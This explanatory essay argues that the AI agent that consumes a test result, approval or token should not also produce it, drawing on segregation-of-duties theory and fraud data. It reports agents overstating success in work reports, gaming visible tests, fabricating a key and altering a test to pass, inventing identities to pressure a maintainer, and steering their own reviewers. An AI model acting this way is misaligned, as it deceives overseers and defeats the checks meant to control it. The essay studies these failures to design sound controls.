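# Separating who makes and who uses the tests, credentials and approvals that authorise AI agents

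## When an agent makes the evidence that authorises its own actions

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Much of this work is software development, where an action usually needs evidence to authorise it, such as a passing test, a password or a colleague's signature. An agent that can write files, start other agents and request passwords can often make that evidence itself, so anyone who relies on the check is relying on the agent's own work. Should the party that makes such evidence be separate from the party that needs it? If so, how can an organisation separate them, and what does it gain?

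### Terms

An instance is one running copy of a model with its own task and context. The context is the text it has before it: instructions, earlier steps, files and tool results. Two instances of one model share their training but can have quite different information about the same job. An orchestrator is the program or agent that starts other agents, instructs them and collects their results.

GitHub is a platform where many software projects keep their code. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a separate line of work on the same code) into another. An automated test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. The part of the test that specifies the correct result is called the oracle. An access token is a string of characters that a computer system accepts as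 proof that the holder may do something, much like a password for programs.

A gating artifact is a test result, credential, approval or record that must exist before an action can go ahead. The gate is the mechanism that checks for the artifact and allows or blocks the action. The consumer is the party whose action the artifact authorises. The producer is the party that creates the artifact or can determine its content, even without writing it.

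### A refund that goes out twice

Suppose an online shop sometimes pays a refund twice. When the payment service is slow to answer a refund request, the shop's website sends the request again, and the service treats the repeat as a new refund. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes nearly the same fault, in which retrying a payment request that timed out leaves two transactions in the database. A common fix is an idempotency key, a label sent with each request so that the service can recognise a repeat.

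The shop gives the job to an agent. The agent changes the code, writes tests for the change and runs them until they pass. It opens a pull request and starts a second instance to review it, which replies that the change looks sound. The agent merges the change, obtains a deployment token (an access token for putting new code into live service) and deploys. Finally, it reports that the fault is gone and that the tests confirm this.

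| Gating artifact | Producer | What it authorises the agent to do |
|---|---|---|
| Passing test result | The agent, which wrote the tests | Put the change forward for merging |
| Approving review | The second instance, and the agent through its instructions to that instance | Merge the change |
| Deployment token | The token service, on the strength of the test result and the review | Put the change live |
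| Closing report | The agent | Close the task as done |

The agent is the consumer in every row. The code change has no row because it is the thing under judgement.

The agent in this example needs a deployment token from a separate service, but that service doesn't independently assess the deployment. It issues a token whenever it finds a passing test result and an approval, and the agent produced the test result and contributed to the review.

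The agent's influence over the review depends on how the second instance starts. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains in its developer documentation that a subagent (an instance that the main agent starts) normally begins with a fresh context, sees none of the earlier conversation, and receives only a written prompt from the main agent. The subagent can read the code if it has the tools. But the agent whose work is under review writes the prompt, so it can ask for a narrow check ("check that a retry no longer creates a second refund") or a broader one ("find any way to get two refunds out of this service"). The main agent also receives the verdict and may summarise it before passing it on. If it starts the reviewer as a "fork", the reviewer gets a copy of the whole conversation so far, including the reasoning it should question.

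None of this is a defect in subagents, since checking was never their main purpose. The software developer Simon Willison thinks they are useful mainly for saving space in the main agent's context, and that the main agent is perfectly capable of reviewing its own output if it has room. He may be right about the agent's competence, but that is a separate question from whether its review is independent.

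### Tests, credentials, approvals and records

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) says that a passing test is evidence only of the behaviour it exercises. If the refund tests send the same request twice within one second, they are evidence only about repeats within one second. Dykstra sees the greatest risk where the workflow that generates or selects the evidence also benefits from the conclusion.

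A credential gives its holder the power to act. The deployment token is not evidence that the refund code is correct, and it works even for someone who shouldn't have it. A false test result does harm only if a gate relies on it, while a credential that should never have been created lets its holder act directly.

An approval is someone's consent, so its worth depends on who gives it. A colleague who approves a change can face questions and sanctions afterwards. Dykstra argues that an agent's approval makes no one responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility to somebody. A human approval can also be recorded without real judgement behind it, and Dykstra lists this mismatch among the things an attacker can exploit.

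In practice, tests, credentials and approvals depend on each other. Testing an agent's code means running it on a machine that may hold credentials. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* therefore tells users of Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, to inspect the proposed changes before they allow automated workflows to run on them. By default those workflows, which typically include the tests, wait until a person clicks a button. GitHub warns administrators that without this step, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach its stored secrets. The approval step protects credentials, but it also means the agent can't learn whether its tests pass until a person approves the run.

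Logs, transcripts and reports are a less obvious case, because they authorise something only when they are used. A log becomes a gating artifact once a scorer grades the work from it, an auditor accepts it, or another agent reads it and carries on from there. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the agent's own report often becomes the main account of what it changed and established, because developers seldom follow each step. They sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 per cent). In one session, an agent reported that it had repaired a database's start-up routine. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, and only then did the agent find that its routine threw away every command it was supposed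 to run.

Calling a report unsupported is a weaker claim than calling it false, and neither means the agent lied. But the errors do seem to lean towards overstating success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the recorded actions contradicted nine of the builders' final reports, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Some builders vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

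Both studies could catch these errors because a separate record of the agent's actions existed. A log that the surrounding system writes automatically and a summary that the agent writes have different producers, even when both are stored in the same folder.

### Four ways the arrangement fails

The gate receives the same passing result in each of the following cases, but the underlying failure is different. Only the last case requires intent on the agent's part.

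When an agent writes both the code and the tests, both can contain the same misreading. Suppose a shop's rule is "one refund per purchase", meaning per item, and the agent takes it to mean per order. The new code refuses a customer who returns two items from the same order, and the new tests confirm that it refuses. Sion and April call the specification S and the agent's interpretation of it Ŝ. The agent derives both the program and the tests from Ŝ, so where Ŝ differs from S, the program and tests match each other but not S. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) applies the point to tests that a model derives from existing code. If the code consistently applies a wrong rule, all of those tests will pass, so adding more of them increases confidence without providing new information. A reviewer who learns the rule from the agent's code or explanation can pick up the same mistake.

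Even if the builder reads the requirements correctly, the tests may cover only what the builder thought of. This is the one failure that Sion and April observed. Their agent built three small services, five times each, and all 15 programs passed the tests hidden from the agent. On one service, the agent rightly tied idempotency keys to the user, so that a retry would count as a repeat even after a new login, but it never tested this. When the researchers planted a fault that tied the keys to the login session instead, the altered program passed every test the agent had written, in all five runs. The harm may therefore come later, when somebody changes working refund code and breaks it, but the agent's tests still pass.

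Passing the gate can also take the place of the task. An agent that works until the tests pass will stop at any program that passes them, and far more programs do that than meet the specification. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the difference on 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could see one set of tests, which checked features singly. A hidden set checked the same features in combination and added no new requirements. The measure is a subtraction:

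Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed)

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Δ rose with program size. The 90th percentile of Δ grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, with wide scatter. One "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs. In the refund case, the equivalent would be code that refuses a second payment only for the order numbers in the tests.

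Zhao and colleagues call all of Δ "reward hacking", which is probably too strong. An agent that tried honestly but could not get the features to work together would score the same, and weaker models showed larger gaps. The lookup table is harder to explain as an honest failure. The agents in SpecBench did not write the visible tests, so having someone else write the tests does not prevent this failure while the agent can see them and keep trying.

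Lastly, an agent can knowingly fabricate the evidence. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student project at Uppsala University, Matter (2026) asked agents to set up software that needed a part they could not access. In one run the missing part was a secret key, which a test used to check a signature. The agent searched for the key and tried to guess it. Then it invented one, wrote a replacement package that supplied it, and changed the expected signature in the test to match.

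No instruction forbade this, so Matter gave the same system a simpler set of impossible tasks and told it in the prompt to report that the setup cannot work rather than replace a missing component. The agents still fabricated in 15 of 24 runs, compared with 16 of 16 without the rule. Breaking an explicit rule is stronger evidence that an agent fabricated knowingly, though not proof. In a simpler system that Matter built, with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem, none of 16 runs cheated. At least some of the fabrication seems to happen because agents have no accepted way to fail.

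Agents can also try to get approvals through fabrication. The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an agent that invented identities in July 2026 to pressure a maintainer into accepting its malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

An agent that edits test files isn't necessarily tampering with them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, records edits to test files in 445 of 504 steps, but the task had asked for new tests. A screen for tampering found no test that an agent had marked to be skipped, and no case in which the agent's version passed while the original tests failed. Such a screen would also find nothing wrong in the refund example if the agent had merely misread the rule or forgotten about logins.

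### Why the question arises now

Programmers have long been advised not to test their own programs. In many software teams, the division of labour helped enforce this advice, because one person wrote the change, a colleague reviewed it, and someone else controlled access to the live system. Accountants and security engineers call the deliberate version segregation of duties, the rule that no one party should control enough of a sensitive process to commit and conceal a wrong alone. When one agent takes over the whole workflow, this separation is lost unless someone restores it.

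*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that directed the company's Codex agents to build a product of about a million lines over five months. The team grew from three engineers to seven, and no person wrote any of the code. The agents also wrote the tests, review comments, release tooling and configuration of the automated checks, so they produced both the checks and the evidence used to pass them. People set priorities and judge outcomes but don't have to review pull requests, and agents often merge their own. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, correcting mistakes takes little effort, while waiting holds up a lot of work. He concedes that having so few blocking checks would be irresponsible in a team with lower output.

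GitHub's default for Copilot is close to the opposite. The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and the person who asked for the work cannot supply the required approval. Without the second restriction, a developer could write a change through the agent and then approve it as though it were somebody else's. GitHub has begun to relax part of this arrangement. Since March 2026, administrators can let automated workflows run on the agent's code without a person first approving the run, because waiting delays the test results (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

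## Segregation of duties in accounting and computer security

Businesses divided up the handling of money long before they had computers. A clerk who both pays out cash and keeps the books can steal and still make the books balance, but needs an accomplice if someone else pays out the cash. Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1970s and tried to state it precisely enough for a machine to enforce. Their simpler versions had gaps, several of which reappear when the workers are AI agents.

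### The four duties

Accountants usually distinguish four duties in any process that moves money or goods. Authorisation means approving a transaction. Custody means controlling the asset, for example through access to the cash drawer, the stockroom or the bank account password. Recording means entering the transaction in the books. Reconciliation means comparing the books with something outside them, such as a bank statement or a stock count, and investigating any differences.

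A small firm can't give each duty to a different person, as a large firm can, so it has to combine some of them. The risk depends on which duties it combines.

| Duties in one person's hands | What that person could do | Why it might stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation and custody | Approve a refund to an invented customer and keep the cash | The bookkeeper sees a properly approved refund and records it in good faith |
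| Authorisation and recording | Cancel a friend's debt | The books show a customer who could not pay |
| Authorisation and reconciliation | Approve payments to an accomplice's company | The same person explains the payments away when checking the bank statement |
| Custody and recording | Pocket the cash from a sale | The sale never enters the books |
| Custody and reconciliation | Take goods from the stockroom | The same person counts the stock and reports the expected number |
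| Recording and reconciliation | Inflate the month's sales to earn a bonus | The same person reports that the books match the bank |

When one person both records transactions and reconciles the accounts, nobody else makes the comparison that would reveal mistakes. This matters even in a firm where everyone is honest, and even though the two duties together don't give anyone access to money.

Reconciliation also depends on who produced the outside evidence. A bank statement is a useful check because it comes from the bank. If a clerk typed up a statement from the firm's own books, the two would agree every month, even when the books were wrong. The shop's agent in the refund example is in much the same position when it writes both the code and the oracle. It also steers the review that authorises the merge, holds the deployment token and writes the closing report, so it comes close to holding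 all four duties.

### Two keys and a certifier

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "separation of privilege" among eight design principles for secure systems. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The principle therefore protects against honest agents that make mistakes or are tricked by outsiders, as well as disloyal ones. This protection disappears if one party can get both keys.

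Clark and Wilson brought the accountants' segregation of duties into computing in 1987, in a comparison of commercial and military security policies. They relied on two mechanisms, well-formed transactions and separation of duty. A well-formed transaction is an approved procedure that keeps the data internally consistent, for instance by never taking money from one account without adding it to another. Separation of duty helps ensure that the data matches what happened in the world. A computer usually can't check whether a delivery arrived, so the company splits the work into steps and has a different person do each one.

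*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, retells Clark and Wilson's example of a company buying goods. The purchase has four steps: ordering the goods, matching the invoice to the order, checking the delivery against the invoice, and authorising the payment. One person doing all four could pay for goods that never existed, and the documents would all match.

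Clark and Wilson's model also requires someone to certify that a procedure does what it should before staff may use it on important data. According to *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997), the model bars anyone who can certify a procedure from executing it. Without that rule, a programmer could write a payment procedure that sends small sums to a private account, certify it and run it, and every later control would accept the payments as legitimate.

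This rule is very close to the one at issue for agents. The certificate is a gating artifact, the certifier is its producer, and the person who runs the procedure is its consumer. But Simon and Zurko noticed a gap. The model listed which user could run which procedure on which data but had no place for the certifier's identity, so a security administrator had to remember who had certified what and enforce the rule by hand. A gate has the same gap if it checks that an approval exists but not where it came from.

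Simon and Zurko say that setting up these permissions was difficult and manual, so administrators seldom repeated it. But an agent may need a new test result and a new approval for every change it makes, perhaps dozens in a day. Dykstra says more generally that institutions' meetings, sign-offs and audits evolved to match the rate at which people produce work.

### Fixed jobs and individual invoices

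The simplest way to separate duties is to give each person a fixed job. Nash and Poland argued in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990) that real offices don't work like this. They described a purchasing department in which clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. When invoices pile up, an officer with time to spare will enter some of them, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one. But no officer ever verifies an invoice that he or she entered.

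Static separation, which fixes each person's job, would forbid this useful flexibility. But if officers could both enter and verify invoices with no other limit, one officer could do both to the same invoice. Nash and Poland therefore applied the rule to each invoice. A user may carry out a step if the user's job allows that type of step and the user has carried out no other step on that invoice. They call this object-based separation. It is a kind of dynamic separation, in which permission depends on what has already happened.

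Their simple implementation gives each invoice a label with a space for every type of step. When a user completes a step, the system records their identity in that space. Before a user takes a later step, the system checks whether their identity is already on the label. If a change to the invoice undoes an earlier check, the system can clear the space for that check and require it again. Code approvals need the same treatment, because an agent can edit the code after a reviewer has approved it.

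Nash and Poland also worried about short absences, such as lunch breaks. If the only person in the office who can authorise payments has already entered the invoice, work stops until a colleague returns. Nash and Poland expected staff to borrow passwords rather than wait. Their remedy lets another qualified person redo the data entry and take responsibility for it, so the first person can authorise the payment.

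Simon and Zurko sorted the variants that had accumulated by 1997:

- **Static separation:** nobody may belong to both of two conflicting roles.
- **Simple dynamic separation:** a person may belong to both roles but may not act in both at once.
- **Object-based separation:** a person may act in both roles, but never twice on the same item.
- **Operational separation:** a person may hold several roles, provided that those roles together don't cover every action in a complete business task.
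- **History-based separation:** a person's roles may cover the whole task, but that person may not perform all of its actions on the same item or set of items.

History-based separation is the most flexible kind and needs the most record-keeping, since the system must track who did what to which item. It can also take account of the order of actions. For example, a purchase approval should count only if the buyer had already completed the purchase order, while two required approvals can usually come in either order.

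Simon and Zurko thought static separation too rigid for human organisations. That objection carries less weight for agents, because an organisation can start another instance when it needs one and so has little reason to let a builder fill in for an absent reviewer. But the builder may also be able to start an instance to review its own work, which would undermine the separation.

### What exclusive roles can enforce

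Most business systems grant access through roles. An administrator attaches permissions to a role such as "Finance" and then assigns people to it. To separate duties, the administrator declares certain roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody can hold both. Li and colleagues insist that this is only a mechanism. The objective is that a sensitive task should need at least some number of people, k, and it can be written without mentioning roles at all. If the task needs permissions p₁ to pₙ, then for every group of k − 1 users:

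permissions(u₁) ∪ … ∪ permissions(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

This means that no group of fewer than k people together holds everything the task requires. For the purchasing example, Li and colleagues suggest that requiring four people may be excessive. They ask for at least three, with one person placing the order and another authorising payment.

They then show how role names can mislead. Alice belongs to Warehouse and Finance, so she can confirm deliveries and authorise payments. Bob belongs to Accounting and Quality. Accounting lets him handle invoices, and Quality lets him place orders, though its name doesn't suggest this. Alice and Bob can therefore complete a purchase that should need three people. The fix is to bar anyone from belonging to more than one of Warehouse, Accounting and Finance, and to keep members of Finance out of the two departments that can place orders.

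Exclusive roles fail in other ways too. If an administrator gives one role every permission in the task, making roles exclusive can't help. If the system only stops people from using two roles in the same session, a user can work in one role, log out, then log back in under the other and finish the job alone. Li and colleagues conclude that this form of the rule, Simon and Zurko's simple dynamic separation, doesn't enforce separation of duty at all. An AI agent could do the same by leaving notes in a file for its next session.

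Even the k-person objective can fail if permissions change partway through a task. In another of their examples, Bob places an order, and an administrator then replaces his permission to order with permission to pay. He never holds both permissions at once, yet he can pay for his own order. To prevent this, the system has to keep a record of what Bob has done as well as what he may do now, or clear unfinished orders before his permissions change.

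Li and colleagues prove that deciding whether exclusions between roles guarantee a k-person policy is coNP-complete, even when the policy requires only two people and each exclusion involves only two roles. Anyone can quickly confirm a loophole once somebody has found it, but no known method finds every loophole quickly in all cases. Existing solvers for this type of problem still often work well in practice. For a two-person policy, it is easier to go through the current users one at a time and see whether any of them holds every permission. This check covers what people can actually do, but it needs repeating whenever permissions change.

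### Who counts as two people

Applying any of these rules involves counting users, which requires knowing which accounts belong to whom. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives permissions a "principal", and the individual behind it a user. One user may have several principals, such as an ordinary account and an administrator's account. Simon and Zurko therefore say that a system should group all of a user's principals before it divides duties.

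Nash and Poland found a commercial product that lacked this grouping, the RGL250, a hand-held device that banks used to authenticate payment instructions. Each instruction needed approval from two officers, one from a green team and one from a yellow team. Managers chose which officers were active each day. For small branches, however, the manufacturer suggested that a manager could also serve as an authorising officer by having a second identity on the device. Nash and Poland supposed that banks accepted this because, with adequate outside controls, nobody in a small branch could conceal an improper switch between roles.

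An agent's second identity has no witnesses to confirm that it is independent of the first. Two instances can have separate accounts, contexts and job titles while one of them decides what the other does.

Standards for checking critical software have long addressed this sort of dependence, which job titles alone don't reveal. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying systems and software, distinguishes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the verifiers took no part in the development and form their own view of the problem. Managerial independence means a separate organisation decides what they examine and how. Financial independence means the developers don't control the verifiers' budget.

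Sion and April adapt technical, managerial and financial independence to agents. For technical independence, the verifier must not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or artifacts, and it may run on a different model. For managerial independence, the builder's orchestration loop must not start, configure or stop the verifier. They replace financial independence with independence of incentives, because a verifier rewarded when the change goes through has the same incentive as the builder. They also bar verifiers from repairing the faults they find, which would make them second builders.

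The reviewer in the refund example has a fresh context, which gives it some technical independence. It has no managerial independence, because the builder started it and wrote its instructions. Its incentives depend on how the builder worded the request.

### The rule for gating artifacts

These ideas can be combined into one condition. For an action x that an artifact a authorises:

producers(a) ∩ controllers(x) = ∅

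The condition is that no party is both a controller of the action x and a producer of the artifact a. The controllers of x are the party that carries out the action and anyone who directs it to do so. The producers of a are the party that made the artifact and anyone who instructed, configured or could replace that party. Producers also include those further up the chain, so if one agent briefs a second, which briefs a third to write the review, all three are producers.

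Let x be merging the refund change and a be the approving review. If the shop's system treats "builder" and "reviewer" as mutually exclusive roles, the workflow passes, because each instance holds one role. It also passes a rule that different users must write and approve a change, if the system counts each instance as a user. It passes history-based separation too, because no instance performs every step. Strict object-based separation would stop the builder from merging a change it had written, but the builder could start a third instance to merge it.

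The formal rule gives a different answer:

controllers(x) = {builder, employee who set the task}

producers(a) = {reviewer, builder, employee who set the task}

The builder is in both sets because it started the reviewer, wrote its prompt and could start another if it disliked the verdict. The employee is in both because the builder was acting on the employee's instructions. By default, GitHub stops people from approving work they asked Copilot to do, which fits the rule here.

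The shop could fix the workflow without a different model or a more capable reviewer. Its code platform could start a reviewer whenever a pull request arrives, using instructions a security team wrote in advance. The verdict would go straight to the gate, and neither the builder nor the employee could edit the instructions or order a new review. The producers would then be the reviewer, the platform and the security team, and none of them controls the merge. The passing tests and the deployment token are separate artifacts, so each needs the same analysis.

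In any firm, somebody can instruct or replace everyone else, so a strict reading of the rule would always put the owner in both sets. Accountants call this problem management override, and it is one reason companies hire outside auditors. For agents, a sensible reading counts only influence that someone can exercise over the particular action and its evidence. An administrator who fixed the review instructions last month and has no part in the refund job would not count as a controller. The shop still has to trust that administrator, preferably with a log that the administrator cannot alter.

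A reviewer also has to read the builder's work, which gives the builder some influence over the verdict. Submitting work for review doesn't normally count as helping to produce the verdict. The distinction is less clear when the reviewer is a language model because, as Dykstra warns, anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can steer its interpretation. If the builder puts an instruction to approve in a code comment and the reviewer follows it, the builder has in effect written the approval.

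### What current guidance asks of agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, for federal agencies, and many companies also use it. Control AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify and document which duties of individuals need separating, and to define access rights that support the separation. One of its examples is that the people who administer access controls should not also administer the audit function. An organisation could apply AC-5 to agents, but the control doesn't specify whether two instances under one orchestrator count as two individuals.

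NIST is preparing "overlays", which select controls from the catalogue and adjust them for particular kinds of AI system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases when NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026. The only outline available covered predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts when a machine will fail. The update was a name change, made after an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

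The agent overlay comes last in the series. In its January outline, NIST (2026) planned to finish all the volumes in 2027 if resources allowed. NIST assumes in the outline that organisations already apply its baseline for moderate-impact systems, which includes separation of duties (AC-5). The outline's provisional list of controls for predictive AI, which NIST describes as incomplete, includes least privilege (giving each user only the access the job needs) but not separation of duties. Least privilege is in the same baseline, so the baseline alone doesn't explain the omission. For now, agencies that run AI agents have the general control but no official interpretation of how it applies to agents.

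OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), OWASP's verification standard for AI requires application logic or a policy engine, rather than the model itself, to enforce access decisions about an agent's actions. The agent then doesn't control the gate that authorises its actions, but the gate will still accept a review that the agent commissioned unless its policy also checks who produced the review.

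Microsoft's advice comes closer to addressing the producer's side. Jing reports that the company's Cloud Adoption Framework, a guide for organisations that use cloud services, recommends multi-agent designs at compliance boundaries. Its example is a financial firm where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. This division of labour is reasonable, but the description would also fit a preparer that starts and briefs its own validator. Of the guidance here, Sion and April's version of managerial independence most closely matches the formal rule, but it is a research proposal that nobody has to follow.

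### Agents that approve one another

According to an industry analysis quoted by Jing, separation of duties may not work for agents at all, because people can't approve their own requests but agents can, by passing them through one another. People sometimes can too, as the bank manager with two identities shows. But a person needs an administrator's help to get a second identity, whereas an agent with the right tool can start a second instance in one step.

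The objection defeats any rule that only compares names, accounts or roles, but it is much weaker against the formal rule. If an agent starts its own approver, or asks a colleague to start one, the chain of instructions leads back to the agent and the approval fails. The approval also fails when an orchestrator starts both a builder and a reviewer to finish one job, even if the two never communicate, because the orchestrator directs the action and also instructed the reviewer. Many ordinary multi-agent designs would fail for this reason.

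Reciprocal approval is a harder case. Suppose two teams each run an agent that the other team doesn't control, and each agent reviews the other's changes. Every action has a separate producer and controller, which satisfies the rule, but each agent could still fall into approving whatever the other sends. A platform could forbid such pairs or assign reviewers at random, much as Clark and Wilson proposed choosing staff at random so that a planned fraud would be safe only by chance. The daily choice of officers on the RGL250 had a similar purpose.

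Random assignment makes collusion harder to arrange but can't rule it out, and proponents of separation of duties have never claimed that it could. Li and colleagues' k-person policy stops any group of k − 1 users but by definition lets k users through. NIST describes AC-5 as reducing the risk of malicious activity "without collusion". Jing also leaves collusion between agents out of scope. Simon and Zurko explain that organisations have accepted this limit for people because a fraud that needs two people is much more likely to be exposed than a fraud that needs one.

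Segregation of duties relies on the risk a would-be thief takes in looking for an accomplice. The person approached may refuse and report it, and either conspirator may later confess. Economists have modelled when such agreements last, but their models assume parties with something to lose. An AI agent that asks another instance to approve a change without checking it runs no obvious risk of that kind, unless the other instance reports the request or somebody reads the log.

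## What fraud cases and audit experiments show about separating duties

Segregation of duties should reduce theft and bring it to light sooner, because a thief needs an accomplice or has to get a false record past an independent checker. Few studies test this directly. Most of the evidence concerns related controls such as surprise audits, and the strongest experiment, on pollution auditors in India, changed several things at once.

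### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years. For its *Occupational Fraud 2026* report, examiners described 2,402 cases, from 143 countries and territories, of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it.

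Examiners also judged which weakness contributed most to each fraud. They blamed missing controls in 33 per cent of cases, overridden controls in 19 per cent, a lack of management review in 18 per cent, and a lack of independent checks or audits in 4 per cent.

It's unclear how many of these frauds better segregation of duties would have stopped. The category of missing controls probably includes both cases where a clerk could approve and pay invoices and cases where a company never counted its stock. ACFE compares losses with and without 18 controls, and segregation of duties isn't one of them. It appears only in a checklist of recommended measures at the end.

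The controls on the list closest to separating duties are management review, surprise audits, and job rotation or mandatory holidays. In a management review, managers check accounts and transactions against company policy. Rotation and holidays put somebody else in charge of an employee's records for a while. The table compares these with three controls that have less to do with dividing up an employee's work.

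| Control | Share of victims that had it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% |
| Job rotation or mandatory holidays | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 49% |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
| Employee support programmes | 63% | $80,000 | $125,000 | 36% |
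| Outside audit of the accounts | 83% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% |

Losses were about half as large at organisations with surprise audits, but also at organisations with a code of conduct, which doesn't check anybody's work. The few organisations without a code probably differ in other ways. Many are small. Among victim organisations with fewer than 100 employees, 57 per cent had a code, compared with 95 per cent of larger ones. The same doubt applies to surprise audits and job rotation, because firms that can afford to rotate staff may also have better accountants and more honest managers.

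The survey also cannot show whether a control prevents fraud, because every organisation in it had suffered a fraud. ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, and accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud. The survey therefore omits frauds that a control deterred and frauds that nobody has discovered. Examiners also chose whether to take part, and more than three quarters of the 10,276 responses were unusable.

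### Frauds with accomplices

Of the cases, 49 per cent involved more than one perpetrator. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. ACFE suggests that people who work together can get round more controls. They probably can, but a large scheme may also need more people.

The pattern is even what one would expect if segregation of duties works. In a firm that divides its duties well, a person acting alone can steal only small sums, so most large thefts will involve accomplices. But the same figures would also appear if segregation did nothing and ambitious thieves recruited more help.

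Simon and Zurko thought that a fraud needing two people was much more likely to be exposed. If so, we might expect group frauds to end sooner, but in ACFE's data the median duration was 12 months whether there was one perpetrator, two, or more. This doesn't refute the argument, because the survey leaves out every scheme that ended at the start when the person approached refused to take part.

Accomplices also come from outside the firm. When examiners were asked who else took part, 48 per cent of their answers were other employees, 29 per cent suppliers and 11 per cent customers. Median losses were higher with outsiders, at $372,000 with customers and $240,000 with suppliers, compared with $200,000 with other employees. Barring a purchasing officer from authorising payments won't stop a supplier from bribing the officer to place an order.

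### Weak controls before a fraud comes to light

A fairer comparison would start with companies before anyone knows which ones have a fraud. American law makes this possible because, since 2004, it has required the auditors of larger listed companies to report on each company's internal controls as well as its accounts. They must disclose any "material weakness", a gap serious enough that a significant misstatement could get into the accounts and stay there.

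Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, found that companies with a material weakness were more likely to have a fraud come to light afterwards. In the 2015 working paper behind the article, Donelson and colleagues compared 1,406 annual reports that disclosed a weakness with 1,406 that didn't, pairing companies whose size, losses, growth and other features made a weakness about equally likely. Of the reports that disclosed a weakness, 2.49 per cent were followed within three years by a fraud coming to light, compared with 0.92 per cent of the others.

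That is 2.7 times the rate, though more than 97 per cent of the reports with a weakness were not followed by a known fraud in that time. Auditors had given no warning of this kind before 91 of the 127 frauds in the full sample came to light.

Disclosing a weakness might attract investigators and so increase the number of frauds found rather than the number committed. To test this, Donelson and colleagues read the legal complaints in the 36 cases that followed a disclosure and found that only three mentioned the weakness. They also found that companies with a weakness scored higher, on average, on a standard measure of signs of accounting manipulation, such as unusual sales growth. Both results make it less likely that disclosure merely attracted investigators, but neither rules it out, since an investigator can follow up a disclosure without citing it.

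The study provides less evidence about segregation of duties than its headline result suggests. Donelson and colleagues separated company-wide weaknesses, such as incompetent accounting staff or a missing internal audit function, from weaknesses confined to particular accounts or processes. Only the company-wide weaknesses predicted frauds that were already under way. Their list of company-wide weaknesses doesn't include poor segregation of duties, so a company with that problem alone would be grouped with those whose weaknesses were confined to particular accounts or processes, and that group showed no significant link to fraud.

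The type of fraud studied may explain this. The complaints named the chief executive or chief financial officer in 115 of the 127 cases. Dividing work between two clerks does little to restrain the people who can give orders to both. It might still restrain the clerks, but the study wasn't about theft by ordinary staff.

Earlier researchers had linked weak controls to poor-quality accounts, and one team concluded that honest errors explained the link better than deliberate manipulation. That finding may be at least as relevant to agents as the one about fraud, because agents often go wrong by misreading a task.

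### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires certain highly polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit. A private firm hired by the factory visits three times a year, samples the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. A factory that submits no audit can lose its water and electricity. The audit report is therefore a gating artifact, and the factory is its consumer. The factory is also one of its producers, because it chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a more lenient one next time.

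The rules already formally separated auditors from factories. The regulator certified audit teams, limited each to 15 factories a year, and could decertify teams that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), well below the cost of taking the samples.

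Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Of 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, most of them in textiles, they randomly assigned 233 to the new arrangement and left 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts, which they argue depend on one another.

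| | Old arrangement | New arrangement | Why this change might not work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | The researchers assign one at random | A poorly paid auditor may still skip the measurements |
| Payment | The factory pays, on average about 24,000 rupees | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees | The factory can still pay the auditor something extra for a good report |
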